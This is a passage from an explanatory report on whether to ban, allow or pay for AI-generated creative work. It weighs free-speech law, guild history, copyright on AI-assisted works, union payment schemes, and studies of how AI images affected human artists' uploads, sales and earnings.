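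Others reach the same conclusion by considering the rights of the people who make the output. Ashkhen Kazaryan, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, says that the rights belong to the people who create and use AI, which is only their tool. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* adds that courts have never required human authorship for First Amendment protection. It cites the Supreme Court's decision to protect violent video games, where some of the action comes from players' encounters with computer-controlled characters.

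But people wrote the propaganda and books and designed the games, so these cases don't settle what happens when a machine produces nearly all of a work. Peter Salib, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that AI outputs aren't anyone's protected speech and belong in less protected categories. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) on First Amendment grounds and wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The mother of a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot had brought the lawsuit, and the parties later settled.

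If the songs are protected, the outcome depends on how strictly the court examines the law. A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, so the government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored rule. A content-neutral law faces an easier test from *Ward v. Rock Against Racism*. The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* (2025) explains that such a law must serve a significant government interest, be narrowly tailored and leave "ample alternative channels of communication". The government may also ban AI content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as obscenity. But *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, from the free-speech group FIRE, says these exceptions are few and narrow, and ordinary songs and illustrations fall outside them.

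A state could argue that its ban is content-neutral, because it treats AI love songs and AI protest songs alike. It could add that anyone may still write and sing the same song without AI, though that would be a poor answer to someone in Aaberg's position. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why it couldn't protect musicians' incomes by labeling AI songs or paying musicians, which would restrict speech less. That would be hard, so a ban on a whole art form to protect jobs looks vulnerable if AI output counts as speech. Barthold thinks sweeping bans on expert advice from AI would also fail, and the Illinois law may be such a ban. A state would have more room for milder rules. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of proposals to license AI models, concludes that whatever protection AI outputs have "does not foreclose regulation".

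### The dispute over craft guilds

Opponents of bans also say that protecting a trade holds back progress. Eli Lehrer, president of the think tank R Street Institute, applies this argument to new kinds of work in Techdirt's *The Policy Risk Of Closing Off New Paths To Value Too Early* (2026). Making long video essays about theme parks would not have looked like a job a generation ago, but some people now make a living from it. Lehrer argues that nobody can predict which new activities will last, so a government that outlaws a new art form may close off work that displaced workers could have done.

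Europe's craft guilds offer a long historical test. From about the twelfth century until the eighteenth or nineteenth, these associations of master craftsmen held the exclusive right to practise their trades in most towns, and many also regulated how their members worked.

Ogilvie (2014) argues in *The Economics of Guilds* that guilds mainly enriched their members at everyone else's expense, and shared the proceeds with the rulers who enforced their privileges. Most excluded women and Jews. In eighteenth-century Paris, the furriers charged even a master's son more than nine years' wages to join. Guilds also kept out cheap goods that customers wanted. In 1661 a German weavers' guild refused to seal the cloth of one member, Jacob Zeyher, because he made "absolutely terrible cloths" and sold them very cheaply, although Zeyher replied that people in Offenburg wanted them like that.

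Guilds often fought new techniques for the same reason. Ogilvie compares places and finds that industries did better where guilds were weak. The Dutch city of Leiden, which limited or banned textile guilds, introduced hundreds of new fabrics between 1580 and 1797. By 1782, 85 per cent of cotton manufacturing in Normandy took place in small enclaves without guilds. The machines of the Industrial Revolution appeared in towns such as Birmingham and Manchester, which had no guilds.

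Epstein (1998) argues in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* that guilds existed mainly to train people. A master spent time and materials on a beginner and recovered the cost later, when the apprentice was skilled but still worked for less than the market wage. If the apprentice left early, the master couldn't recover that cost, and a rival who had paid nothing for the training could afford to offer the apprentice higher wages. Guilds punished masters and apprentices who broke the agreement, and found an apprentice a new master if the first one died.

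Epstein argues that this system also spread inventions, because workshops clustered together and newly trained workers travelled from town to town. He cites an estimate that labour productivity in the guilds' high-quality woollen industry rose by about 240 per cent between the late thirteenth and the seventeenth century. Some refusals of new machines were also sensible. Early fulling mills, which pounded cloth to thicken it, damaged better fabrics, so makers of fine cloth resisted them but accepted improved versions.

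Ogilvie answers that people learned the same trades without guilds, through private contracts that ordinary courts enforced. She says guilds prosecuted outsiders because the outsiders' skills were as good as their members'. Her comparisons aren't experiments, and a town without guilds may have prospered for other reasons, such as its location. But she finds the same pattern in many industries and countries, which makes coincidence a weak explanation.

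The two historians come closest to agreeing about machines that let unskilled workers replace craftsmen, the kind of invention that most resembles an image generator. Epstein says that craftsmen tended to oppose such machines and to favour techniques that made skill more valuable. Opposition was strongest among poorer masters, and guilds were most restrictive in bad times, when they acted as what he calls "recession cartels". His defence of guilds therefore gives little support to a ban on AI output, which copies their resistance to labour-saving machines without training anyone.

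Ogilvie's criticism of guilds doesn't fully apply to Bandcamp's ban on AI music either. Anyone can post hand-made music there, whatever their sex, religion or parentage, and without a master's permission. The ban excludes a method of making music, so it harms newcomers less than a guild's control over membership did.

Resistance to machines can do harm even when it doesn't come from ignorance. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, regards it as usually the rational choice of people protecting their interests. He also allows that some resistance does good, since changing technology too quickly can slow progress. After the First World War, American aircraft makers changed their designs so often that they probably delayed a cheap standard plane.

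### How competition between cities weakened the guilds

Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, offer an explanation of why guild resistance eventually collapsed in England. Their model has two cities, each with workshops that employ skilled craftsmen. A workshop can pay a fixed cost to adopt a machine that raises output per worker and needs only unskilled labour. Two conditions decide what happens:

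a workshop wants the machine if: its own extra profit from using it ≥ the fixed cost

the craftsmen give way if: the extra profit of the city's whole industry ≥ the wages they would lose

In an isolated city, the first condition can hold without the second. Households there spend a fixed amount on cloth, so a workshop that adopts a machine gains by taking customers from the others. If every workshop adopts one, those gains cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the craftsmen would lose £200 a year and the workshops together would gain only £150. The workshops can't afford to compensate the craftsmen, who form a guild and block the machine. Then a better road lets the workshops sell to the next city, which adds £100 to their gain. The new total of £250 is enough to cover the craftsmen's losses, so the guild stops blocking the machine.

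A larger population doesn't have the same effect if the city remains isolated, because its workshops still only take customers from one another. In an earlier model, from *Resistance to Technology Adoption* (Desmet and Parente, 2013), the cause was market size, and the model fitted data on Italian guilds over five centuries. Both mechanisms can fit the history of guilds, which is a reason not to put too much weight on either.

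The 2018 version does give direct evidence that places competed. The number of people living in other cities within 20 kilometres of the average English city rose from 1,300 around 1700 to about 74,000 by 1800. In 1794 mill owners in Gloucester began to use the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth, on rough cloth. Workers in Wiltshire and Somerset had kept the machine out, sometimes violently, but stopped resisting when they began losing business to Gloucester. A platform or state that bans AI work when others don't may face similar pressure, as cities did over the ribbon loom.

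### Paying the people who lose

Workshops in the model overcome resistance by compensating craftsmen, and many opponents of bans want governments to do something similar today. Lehrer, for instance, recommends policies that encourage retraining. Such support can go to the people who have lost work, whereas a ban also raises the earnings of artists whom AI never threatened. A ban's cost per job is also hard to see because buyers pay it through higher prices.

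The earlier example of an invented illustration market shows when compensation would be the better policy. Illustrators there lost 300 six-hour jobs a month, at $120 each, and people made 5,000 extra pictures. Suppose each client who switched is $60 better off, after allowing for a poorer picture, and each extra picture is worth $2 to the person who made it. Buyers then gain $28,000 a month. If the illustrators fill those hours with other work at $12 an hour, they lose $14,400, which the buyers could cover and still come out ahead. If they find no other work, they lose $36,000, which is more than the buyers gain. The argument against a ban is much stronger where displaced people find new work quickly, which many of Britain's hand spinners apparently did not.

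Supporters of a ban reply that even where the gains are large enough to compensate workers, the winners often don't pay. The history behind the guild model supports this. Desmet and colleagues explain that "buying out" the craftsmen stands for several ways of ending resistance, including poor relief from local taxes, but also private guards for factories and lobbying the government to send troops. The British army put down both the Lancashire riots of 1779 and the Luddite machine-breaking of 1811–13. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that adequate wage supplements would cost $1.1 trillion, which gives workers today another reason to doubt that help will come. Lehrer mentions retraining only in passing and proposes no programme or budget. An illustrator might reasonably prefer a ban, which a platform can adopt this week, over assistance that a legislature may never fund.

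Making books and pictures cheaper also does not settle what developers owe the people whose work trained the tools. Krass reports that in the best-selling novels with substantial AI text, about 45 per cent of the text consisted of rare expressions found in existing books. Without the same figure for human-written best-sellers, it is hard to say how much of that is copying. In *Will AI Obliterate the Rule of Law?*, Matthew Butterick, a professional artist and critic of AI companies, accepts that new technology displaces some jobs and says he does not object to competition. He objects that many AI products are "based on massive violations of law". But a ban on AI output would be a poor remedy, because it would keep the products off the market without paying the people whose work went into them.

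## The case for authorship rules and payment instead of a ban

Many unions and writers' organisations would accept AI work on the market if the people whose work went into it received credit and pay. They rely mostly on authorship rules and payment rules. An authorship rule denies the seller of machine-made work the exclusive rights that a human author gets. A payment rule makes an AI developer, studio or record company pay people for the use of their work, or for a job that a machine has taken over. Both would leave AI output legal but make it less profitable.

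### What copyright covers in a mixed work

American copyright protects only what a human created. In the leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture and named his machine as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. The court based its decision on the rest of the Copyright Act, which is written on the assumption that an author can own property, sign documents and leave heirs. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

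Few sellers name a machine as the author, so the ruling doesn't settle most commercial cases. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the appeals court to consider.

For works that mix human and machine contributions, the Copyright Office looks at each part separately. Under the position it set out in January 2025, copyright covers:

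- text, images or music that a person made without AI;
- a person's own work that they fed into a generator, as far as it is still perceptible in the output;
- a person's creative changes to the output;
- a person's creative selection and arrangement of AI-made pieces.

US copyright doesn't cover what a system produces from prompts alone, even very detailed ones, because in the US Copyright Office's view a prompt conveys ideas and the system largely determines how to express them. The Office reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic whose author, Kris Kashtanova, wrote the words and generated the pictures with Midjourney. Copyright covers the comic's words and arrangement but not the individual pictures, so anyone in the United States can print one of the pictures on a T-shirt, though they can't reprint the comic.

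*Allen v. Perlmutter* challenges the rule on prompts. Jason Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture that he says took at least 624 Midjourney prompts. The Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not give up his claim to the parts that Midjourney generated. Allen sued in Colorado federal court in 2024, arguing that his prompts gave him enough control to be the author. By early 2026, both sides had asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. If repeated prompting makes someone an author, the human-authorship requirement will exclude much less AI work, since almost anyone can do it.

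Chinese courts also require a human author but have been more willing to find one. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man who used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman owned the copyright in it, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own judgement. It ordered a blogger who had used the picture without permission to apologise and pay him 500 yuan. But in 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to AI pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair, partly because she had no record of how she had made them. Someone who makes a picture by prompting an AI may therefore be able to stop people copying it in China but not in the United States.

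### Where refusing copyright works like a ban

A film studio spends a great deal before it earns anything, and it recovers the money by selling exclusive rights for cinemas, streaming services and toys. If a machine generated the main character from prompts, other companies could sell toys of that character or put it in their own films, and the studio might not recover its costs. The studio therefore has a strong reason to pay people to create anything it needs to own.

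This is only a partial ban, even for the studio. Copyright would still cover the script, the editing and the performances of human actors. The studio could also generate crowds and distant buildings without much risk, because hardly anyone would want to copy them. A single artist who reworks a generated character may add enough to give the studio something it can copyright. That would protect far fewer jobs than requiring people to draw the whole film.

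Someone who sells AI-generated background music needs exclusive rights much less. A track costs almost nothing to generate, so the seller has little to recover, and streaming services pay by the play. A rival could copy the track, but making a new one is just as cheap. The seller can also claim to have composed the music, and may not have to prove it unless a dispute reaches court.

Weak copyright does not seem to have discouraged people from selling AI work. American law already gave no copyright to purely machine-made work when AI-written ebooks spread on Amazon and AI songs spread on streaming services. Refusing copyright can even make AI work harder for people to compete with, because a publisher that finds an unprotected picture online can use it on a book cover without paying anyone, including the person who generated it.

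The Authors Guild's *Legislative Proposals to Protect the Creative Professions* (2023), which other groups of American writers, artists and songwriters also signed, argued that granting copyright to AI output would encourage companies to generate work "in place of hiring human creators". This argument is persuasive when applied to studios and large publishers. But the document also warned that cheap, mass-produced work would dilute the market, and the sellers of such work need copyright least.

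### Proposals for consent and payment

The human-authorship requirement doesn't entitle anyone to payment, so most of the groups that support it also want rules on payment. The Authors Guild asked Congress to deny copyright to AI output and to require permission and payment for training, public lists of training data, and labels on AI work. It also wanted creators to have a right to payment when AI output copies their recognisable style. American copyright law doesn't protect style, so this would give creators a claim against many pictures and stories that don't infringe copyright today.

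A developer can't easily negotiate with millions of writers and artists. The Guild proposed collective licensing, which music and television already use. Creators would register with an organisation that negotiates fees with AI companies and shares out the money, keeping some back for people who register later. They could still license their work directly, and more than one organisation could operate in each industry. The Guild asked Congress to confirm that this would not break antitrust law, since an organisation that sets one price for many competing sellers could be liable for price fixing.

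British unions want developers to obtain a creator's permission in advance. TUC's *AI for Creative Workers*, a manifesto from the country's trade union federation, rejects a system that allows training unless the creator objects. The federation wants one scheme for past uses that nobody agreed to and another for future uses. It also compares five ways to pay, which differ mainly in how much control workers keep:

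| Scheme | Who sets the terms | Can a worker refuse? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licence on union terms | Union | Yes | Many separate contracts, weak enforcement |
| Collective licence | Union or licensing body | Only if the licence allows it | Covers only firms that take part |
| Statutory licence | Legislature | No | Inflexible terms |
| Levy on AI revenue | Legislature | No | No credit for the worker |
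| Payment by registration | Government | No | Pay unlikely to match developers' gains |

The schemes that reach the most people therefore give up consent, which the federation calls fundamental. They may also pay very little. If a levy raised £200 million a year and two million people claimed a share, each would get £100 on average. That could be fair payment for the use of old work, but it wouldn't replace an illustrator's lost commissions.

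Some of the money might never reach workers. The TUC points out that companies routinely require creative workers to sign over all their rights permanently to get the job. A developer that licenses a studio's archive can then pay only the studio.

The American Federation of Musicians says Universal and Warner have not paid its members their share of AI licensing income. It sued both companies in June 2026, and in October it launched its "Human Made, Human Paid" campaign ahead of contract talks with the major record companies. According to Complete Music Update's *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026), the union believes a "new use" clause in its existing contract entitles its members to a share of what the companies earn from Udio, but the companies interpret the clause differently. Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* (2026)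 notes that in 2024 the same companies had accused Suno and Udio of replacing human artists with "massive quantities of AI created sounds". A licence gives the companies income from those sounds, but musicians benefit only if their contract gives them a share.

AFM planned to press for consent and credit as well as pay in its contract talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records, which were due to resume on 3 November. In its account of AFM's campaign, the artists' rights blog The Trichordist argues that a record company may own the copyright in a recording without owning the singer's right to control the use of her voice and identity. If so, an AI developer that wants to imitate her would need her permission as well as the company's.

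### What writers and actors have won

Hollywood's unions have put some of these ideas into contracts. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, a studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft, but the draft doesn't count as source material, so the studio can't use it to justify reducing the writer's credit or pay. The rule allows AI drafts but makes them less useful for cutting costs.

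The Writers Guild of America's new contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps the 2023 protections and adds a rule on AI training, according to the guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026). A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild, which can then ask to discuss the licence, including pay for the writers. The summary mentions no minimum payment, so a company could apparently hold the discussion and still pay nothing.

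Actors won a limit on "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that don't replicate any particular actor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that producers may use them only if they bring "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one. Union leaders expect this and other terms to keep such use minimal. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes a looser commitment, in which producers state that they don't intend to use synthetic performers in human roles without that extra value. The limit's effect will depend heavily on whether saving money counts as value. The four-year contract runs until June 2030, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), and the tools will probably change a great deal before then.

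Singers have the clearest example of a rule that allows AI work but makes its user pay. For tracks with a purely synthetic voice, SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) requires the record company to pay streaming royalties into a fund "as though a human performer had voiced the track". The company therefore saves less by replacing a singer, and the fund still receives money if it does. But a fund can't give a particular singer the job she would have had. The fund American musicians won from record companies in the 1940s had the same problem. The rule also doesn't cover someone selling generated background music from home, who owes nothing because they haven't signed such a contract.

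### How payment can increase displacement

Payment can raise creators' incomes while causing them to lose most of their sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a model of a marketplace similar to a stock-photo site. Two creators sell pictures, and the platform trains an image generator on their work. The platform first sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Each creator then decides whether to stay, and then the buyers choose.

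A buyer compares:

gain from a creator's picture = its quality − its price − the mismatch with the buyer's taste

gain from an AI picture = its quality − its price

The second line has no mismatch because a buyer can prompt the AI for exactly the picture they want. In the simplest case, the quality of AI pictures is the average quality of the two creators' pictures. If one creator leaves, she withdraws her pictures from training and the AI gets worse.

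In the example below, two creators each receive 30 per cent of the revenue from their own pictures. They get nothing from AI sales unless the platform pays them for training on their work. If it does, they also split 30 per cent of AI revenue equally, and either can refuse to let the platform train on her work.

The table applies the formulas of Luo and colleagues to their illustrative values, converted into dollars for a market of 1,000 buyers. A picture that fits a buyer's taste perfectly is worth $7 to that buyer if the stronger creator made it and $4 if the weaker creator did. An AI picture is worth $5.50 to every buyer.

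| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
| Stronger creator's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |

When the platform doesn't pay for training, it keeps the whole $5.50 from an AI picture but only about $2.46 from a creator's, so it would like to raise the price of creators' pictures to push more buyers towards AI. But the weaker creator spends about $52 to stay in the market, and $3.51 is the highest price at which her sales cover that. At any higher price she would leave and take her training data with her, so the platform sets the price at $3.51.

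Payment removes that limit because the weaker creator's $763 share of AI revenue is enough for her to stay even if nobody buys her pictures. The platform can now charge $6.25 for creators' work, a price that only the buyers whose taste is closest to the stronger creator's will pay. AI pictures have the same quality and price in both cases, so the extra displacement comes entirely from the higher price of human work.

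Both creators end up with more money, but buyers' gain falls from about $620 to less than $30. The platform's profit also falls, from about $4,290 to $3,890, so with these values it would pay creators only if the law required it. When creators' costs are higher, the platform spends more to keep up their sales, and it may pay them voluntarily.

The first column shows roughly what a ban on the platform's own AI would achieve. Without AI, the two creators together sell 550 pictures and earn $454. With AI and payment, they sell 75 and earn $1,667. Someone who cares most about creators' incomes should prefer payment, but someone who wants people to keep making pictures for an audience may prefer the ban. Improving the AI widens the gap. If the generator's own quality rises by $1.50, the paid creators sell nothing, though they earn even more from their data.

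This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the platform controls prices. An illustrator who sets her own prices could undercut the AI and keep some customers, so the model is of little use for understanding freelance commissions.

The model also assumes that a creator who leaves takes her training data with her. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to old pictures would have less reason to protect anyone's sales. The same is probably true of a platform with thousands of creators, where losing one would hardly affect the AI. On such a platform, refusing payment might leave creators with neither sales nor income from training.

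The effort of prompting also matters, though the simplest version assumes there is none. With the values in the table, each buyer would have to find using the AI as much trouble as losing about $3.60 before the weaker creator sold anything again. Changing how creators divide the money makes less difference. If their shares depended on quality, the weaker creator would get $555 from AI sales instead of $763, but she still wouldn't sell any pictures.

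### What photographers did when they were not paid

Photographers on Unsplash, a large free stock photo site, held back work when the company released their pictures for AI training, much as the model assumes. In August 2020 Unsplash published a set of 25,000 nature pictures that anyone could use to train commercial AI. The photographers weren't paid and couldn't opt out, though they could delete their pictures or accounts.

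In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) compared 8,298 photographers who had pictures in the dataset with 3,754 whose pictures also met the criteria but were left out. The company's database picked eligible pictures in a nearly arbitrary order, which makes the comparison more convincing than one between people who chose different sites. Using difference-in-differences, they found that inclusion led photographers to upload about 37 per cent fewer pictures a month, or roughly one fewer.

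The photographers with most at stake reacted most strongly. Those who advertised themselves as available for hire uploaded about 1.6 fewer pictures a month, compared with 0.7 fewer for the others. The reduction was 22 per cent for people with one picture in the set and 45 per cent for those with several. The overall reduction also grew from 34 per cent to 49 per cent after August 2022, when capable image generators became widely available. Photographers who also used Instagram did not cut back similarly there, so they seem to have withheld pictures from Unsplash rather than given up photography.

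One weakness is that the affected photographers had been uploading more than twice as many pictures as the comparison group. If both groups had cut back by the same percentage, the affected photographers' uploads would have fallen by a larger number, which would have looked like an effect of the release. Peukert and colleagues also ran a test based on percentage changes. Its result broadly agreed with the main one but was sensitive to the people who uploaded the most.

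The study shows that using people's work without asking or paying can reduce the supply of new work. It doesn't show that payment would have prevented this, because Unsplash paid nobody in either group for the release. The affected photographers were three times as likely to join a later programme that pays contributors and forbids AI training on their pictures. That suggests they wanted money or control, but the programme offers both, so their choice doesn't show which mattered. Most people on Unsplash let anyone use their pictures for free, so photographers who live on licence fees might respond differently.

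### Where the three views part

The choice between a ban, an open market and payment depends on four disputed questions. The first is whether shutting AI out brings work back to people, as supporters of a ban expect, or whether buyers mostly go without. The second is whether a ban works when other platforms and countries still allow AI work, since it would protect few people if sales simply moved there. The third is who should bear the burden. A ban raises prices and reduces choice for buyers, taxpayers fund income support, and developers and platforms fund payment schemes, though they may pass the cost on. The fourth is whether enough buyers prefer human work once they can recognise it. If they do, labels might protect its makers as well as a ban would, with less burden on everyone else.

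## What happened to human creators where AI output was let in or shut out

In December 2022 a large stock-image platform announced that it would start selling AI-generated pictures, except in categories built around brand names, such as Starbucks cafés. Photographers who sold pictures in other categories, such as tennis balls, would soon have AI competitors. Goldberg and Lam (2025) used this difference in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* to estimate how AI images affect people who make pictures without AI.

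The platform in effect banned AI output from the brand-name categories, though it did so over copyright worries and not to protect photographers. The categories open to AI and those closed to it shared one website and one price list. The study also includes sales figures, which most research on AI and artists lacks.

### Opening part of a stock-image market

Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search keywords, including 395 brand names, as a small separate market. The keywords returned about 3.3 million images by 62,000 sellers. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and every image costs the same. Sellers get 33 per cent of the net price, so an image used on a $30 plan for ten images earns its seller about $1. Sellers had to label any image made even partly with AI, and the platform could close the account of anyone who lied.

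The estimates come from a difference-in-differences analysis, with the brand-name categories as the comparison group. AI images went on sale about six months after the announcement. From then on, the open categories had 88 per cent more active sellers a month, 78 per cent more new images and 39 per cent more sales than expected from the comparison group. The number of people selling new images made without AI was 23 per cent lower.

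The figures for images and sales understate the change. They are coefficients from a regression on logarithms, which are close to ordinary percentages only when they are small. The conversion for a coefficient b is:

percentage change = (e^b − 1) × 100

A coefficient of 0.786 therefore means 119 per cent more new images, and 0.390 means 48 per cent more sales. The table converts all the main estimates this way, so the figures for sellers differ from the published ones by about one percentage point.

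| Change in open categories, relative to brand-name ones | First six months after the announcement | Once AI images were on sale |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | −11% | +119% |
| New images made without AI | −14% | −20% |
| All active sellers | −14% | +89% |
| Sellers of new images made without AI | −16% | −22% |
| Sales of all new images | −11% | +48% |
| Sales of new images made without AI | −13% | −32% |

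The first column shows that people were already uploading less before AI images went on sale. Competition can't explain that part of the fall, so some sellers seem to have reacted to the announcement. The count of people selling pictures made without AI can also mislead, because a photographer who switched entirely to AI images would drop out of it even if she was earning more than before.

The sales figures suggest that shutting AI out would return some work to people but leave buyers with fewer images. On the main estimates, for every 100 new images that an open category would have sold without AI, it sells 148 with AI, of which 68 are human-made and 80 are AI images. Human sellers lose 32 sales, so about 40 per cent of the AI images sold took a sale from a human-made one. A ban would return those 32 sales to human sellers, but total sales would fall by 48.

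That 40 per cent growth in total sales is less certain than the loss to human sellers. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that it sold in the month it appeared. When they instead spread sales over the delays they saw in a smaller sample, total sales grew by only 13 per cent, while sales of human-made images still fell by 34 per cent. On those figures, about 72 per cent of AI sales displaced human ones.

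Prices on the platform are fixed, so a fall of about a third in sales means roughly a third less income from new human-made images. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring lost earnings. The estimate leaves out royalties on older images and repeat sales of the same image, as well as any income sellers earned from their own AI images.

The remaining sales of human-made images also became concentrated among fewer sellers. Goldberg and Lam measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of sellers' market shares. It rose by about 540 points from an average of 1,400, roughly the change from seven equal sellers in a category to five. Human-made images also lost more sales in the larger categories (38 per cent) than in the smaller ones (23 per cent), which does not fit well with Goldberg and Lam's warning that niche markets are at particular risk.

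The platform requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this rule helps human photographers set their work apart from AI images. Uploads of human-made pictures fell by 17 per cent in categories that mostly show people, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. But sales of human-made pictures fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the rule may have kept photographers working without protecting their sales.

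Buyers gained more choice, and they chose AI images even though these cost as much as human-made ones. The images they bought also scored higher, by less than 1 per cent, on a measure of quality that estimates an image's chance of selling from what sold before AI. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) reports the researchers' conclusion that their findings don't support a ban. That conclusion involves a judgement about how to weigh buyers' gains against sellers' losses, because their paper doesn't fully calculate how much each group gained or lost.

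### When sellers change categories

The comparison works only if AI's arrival in the open categories did not affect the brand-name ones. But photographers can sell in both, so someone who used to photograph tennis balls could start photographing branded trainers, where AI images aren't allowed.

Suppose each group of categories gets 100 new human-made images a month, and photographers then move 10 from the open group to the closed one. The open group falls to 90 and the closed group rises to 110. Difference-in-differences gives a loss of 20 images, although the open group lost only 10 and the platform lost none. If many images moved this way, the true damage to human sellers is smaller than it appears in the table.

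The comparison can also understate the loss. A photographer who gives up on the platform altogether stops uploading brand pictures too, which lowers uploads in the comparison group.

Buyers might also switch between open and closed categories, so Goldberg and Lam repeated the comparison using brand-name categories whose images looked least like those in the open ones. The fall in human uploads shrank from 20 to 13 per cent, and the fall in the number of people selling human-made images shrank from 22 to 17 per cent. This doesn't settle whether sellers switched categories, because a photographer can move to a subject that looks nothing like her old one.

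A ban on AI images in one category could therefore help photographers by preserving their sales in that category and by giving photographers from other categories a market to move into. But the newcomers would compete with the photographers already there, and a ban on all AI images would remove this reason to move.

### Artists who posted less

Studies of art-sharing sites mostly count posts, which are a poor measure of income. An illustrator may post fewer free pictures because she is discouraged, because she is busy with paid work, or because she doesn't want a developer to train AI on them.

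AI-generated illustrations spread on Pixiv after 3 October 2022, when the American company Anlatan added an anime-style image generator to NovelAI, its AI writing service. By November, AI accounted for 22 per cent of new illustrations but only 4 per cent of new comics. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* compares the two groups of artists and estimates that uploads by illustrators who didn't use AI fell by 10.1 per cent. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of established artists took up AI, so nearly all the competition came from newcomers.

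Two of the study's results suggest that the competition affected artists' businesses. Illustrators who linked to a site where fans could pay them cut their uploads by 14.3 per cent. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like. Artists depend on that attention because they post free pictures to find fans who will pay for a subscription or a commission. Both uploads and bookmarks fell most for illustrators who drew characters that AI users had posted in large numbers.

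The 15 per cent of illustrators who were most exposed tried to adapt. Some stopped using the descriptive tags common on AI pictures, and others drew for more series; someone who had drawn only Pokémon might add Naruto. These changes don't show what the illustrators earned. The study covers the months around the launch, before pixiv barred AI work from its paid services in May 2023, so it can't show whether that ban helped them.

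The fall was larger on DeviantArt, another big art site, but probably for a different reason. In November 2022 the site introduced its own image generator, DreamUp, and by default entered every artist's work into the training data. It reversed the default after two days of protest. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, followed 6,835 artists whose work the site had featured. Digital artists who didn't use AI then posted 21 per cent fewer works a month, compared with people who made things such as jewellery and dolls by hand.

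But digital artists who also used Instagram didn't post less there. They seem to have kept making pictures but withheld them from the site that had put their work into a training set, much as photographers did on Unsplash. Lin also found no sign that AI pictures were drawing viewers away from artists who didn't use AI. Artists who adopted AI posted 55 to 60 per cent more.

Whether a ban would help depends on why artists cut back. If Pixiv's illustrators did so because AI pictures took their viewers, removing those pictures might bring the illustrators back. DeviantArt's artists were apparently worried about training, so a rule on AI training would address their complaint more directly than a ban on output. The 21 per cent figure comes from artists good enough to be featured, and it may exaggerate the effect on a typical artist, since on Pixiv the most productive 1 per cent of illustrators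 cut back far more than the rest.

### A commissions market that grew

The results were very different on a Chinese platform where customers commission art from freelancers. On 6 October 2022, three days after NovelAI's image generator appeared, hackers released the model behind it, and people in China who had been unable to use such tools could now run one for free. The model was good only at anime-style pictures. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) compared commissions for anime characters and wallpaper images, using 197,068 records from January 2022 to February 2023.

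They report that average prices for the anime pictures fell by 64 per cent, while orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue by 56 per cent. These figures fit together as changes in logarithms (−0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57), which would mean that the average price fell by 47 per cent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 per cent. The figures can't all be ordinary percentages, because revenue would then have fallen by a fifth (0.36 × 2.21 ≈ 0.80).

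Most of the revenue, which is a closer measure of income than the number of posts, went to established artists. Those who had registered before the leak won 97 per cent of the orders that followed it. This is strong evidence that newcomers using AI did not immediately push established artists out, though the data cover only about five months and do not separate established artists who adopted AI from those who didn't.

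More revenue doesn't necessarily mean better-paid work. Suppose an artist used to complete 10 commissions a month at $100 each and spent six hours on each one. She earned $1,000 for 60 hours, or about $17 an hour. If she now gets 33 commissions at $53 each, she earns $1,749, but drawing them all by hand takes 198 hours and pays less than $9 an hour. With AI she might finish each picture in two hours, or 66 hours in total, and earn $26.50 an hour. The same market growth could therefore raise hourly pay for artists who used AI and lower it for those who refused to.

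The extra orders were mostly cheap pictures for personal use. Commercial orders, which carry a different licence, stayed fairly stable in price, number and revenue. Zhang and colleagues conclude that customers, artists and the platform can all benefit. This is convincing for customers, who got many more pictures at about half the price. A ban on AI-assisted commissions would probably have prevented much of that.

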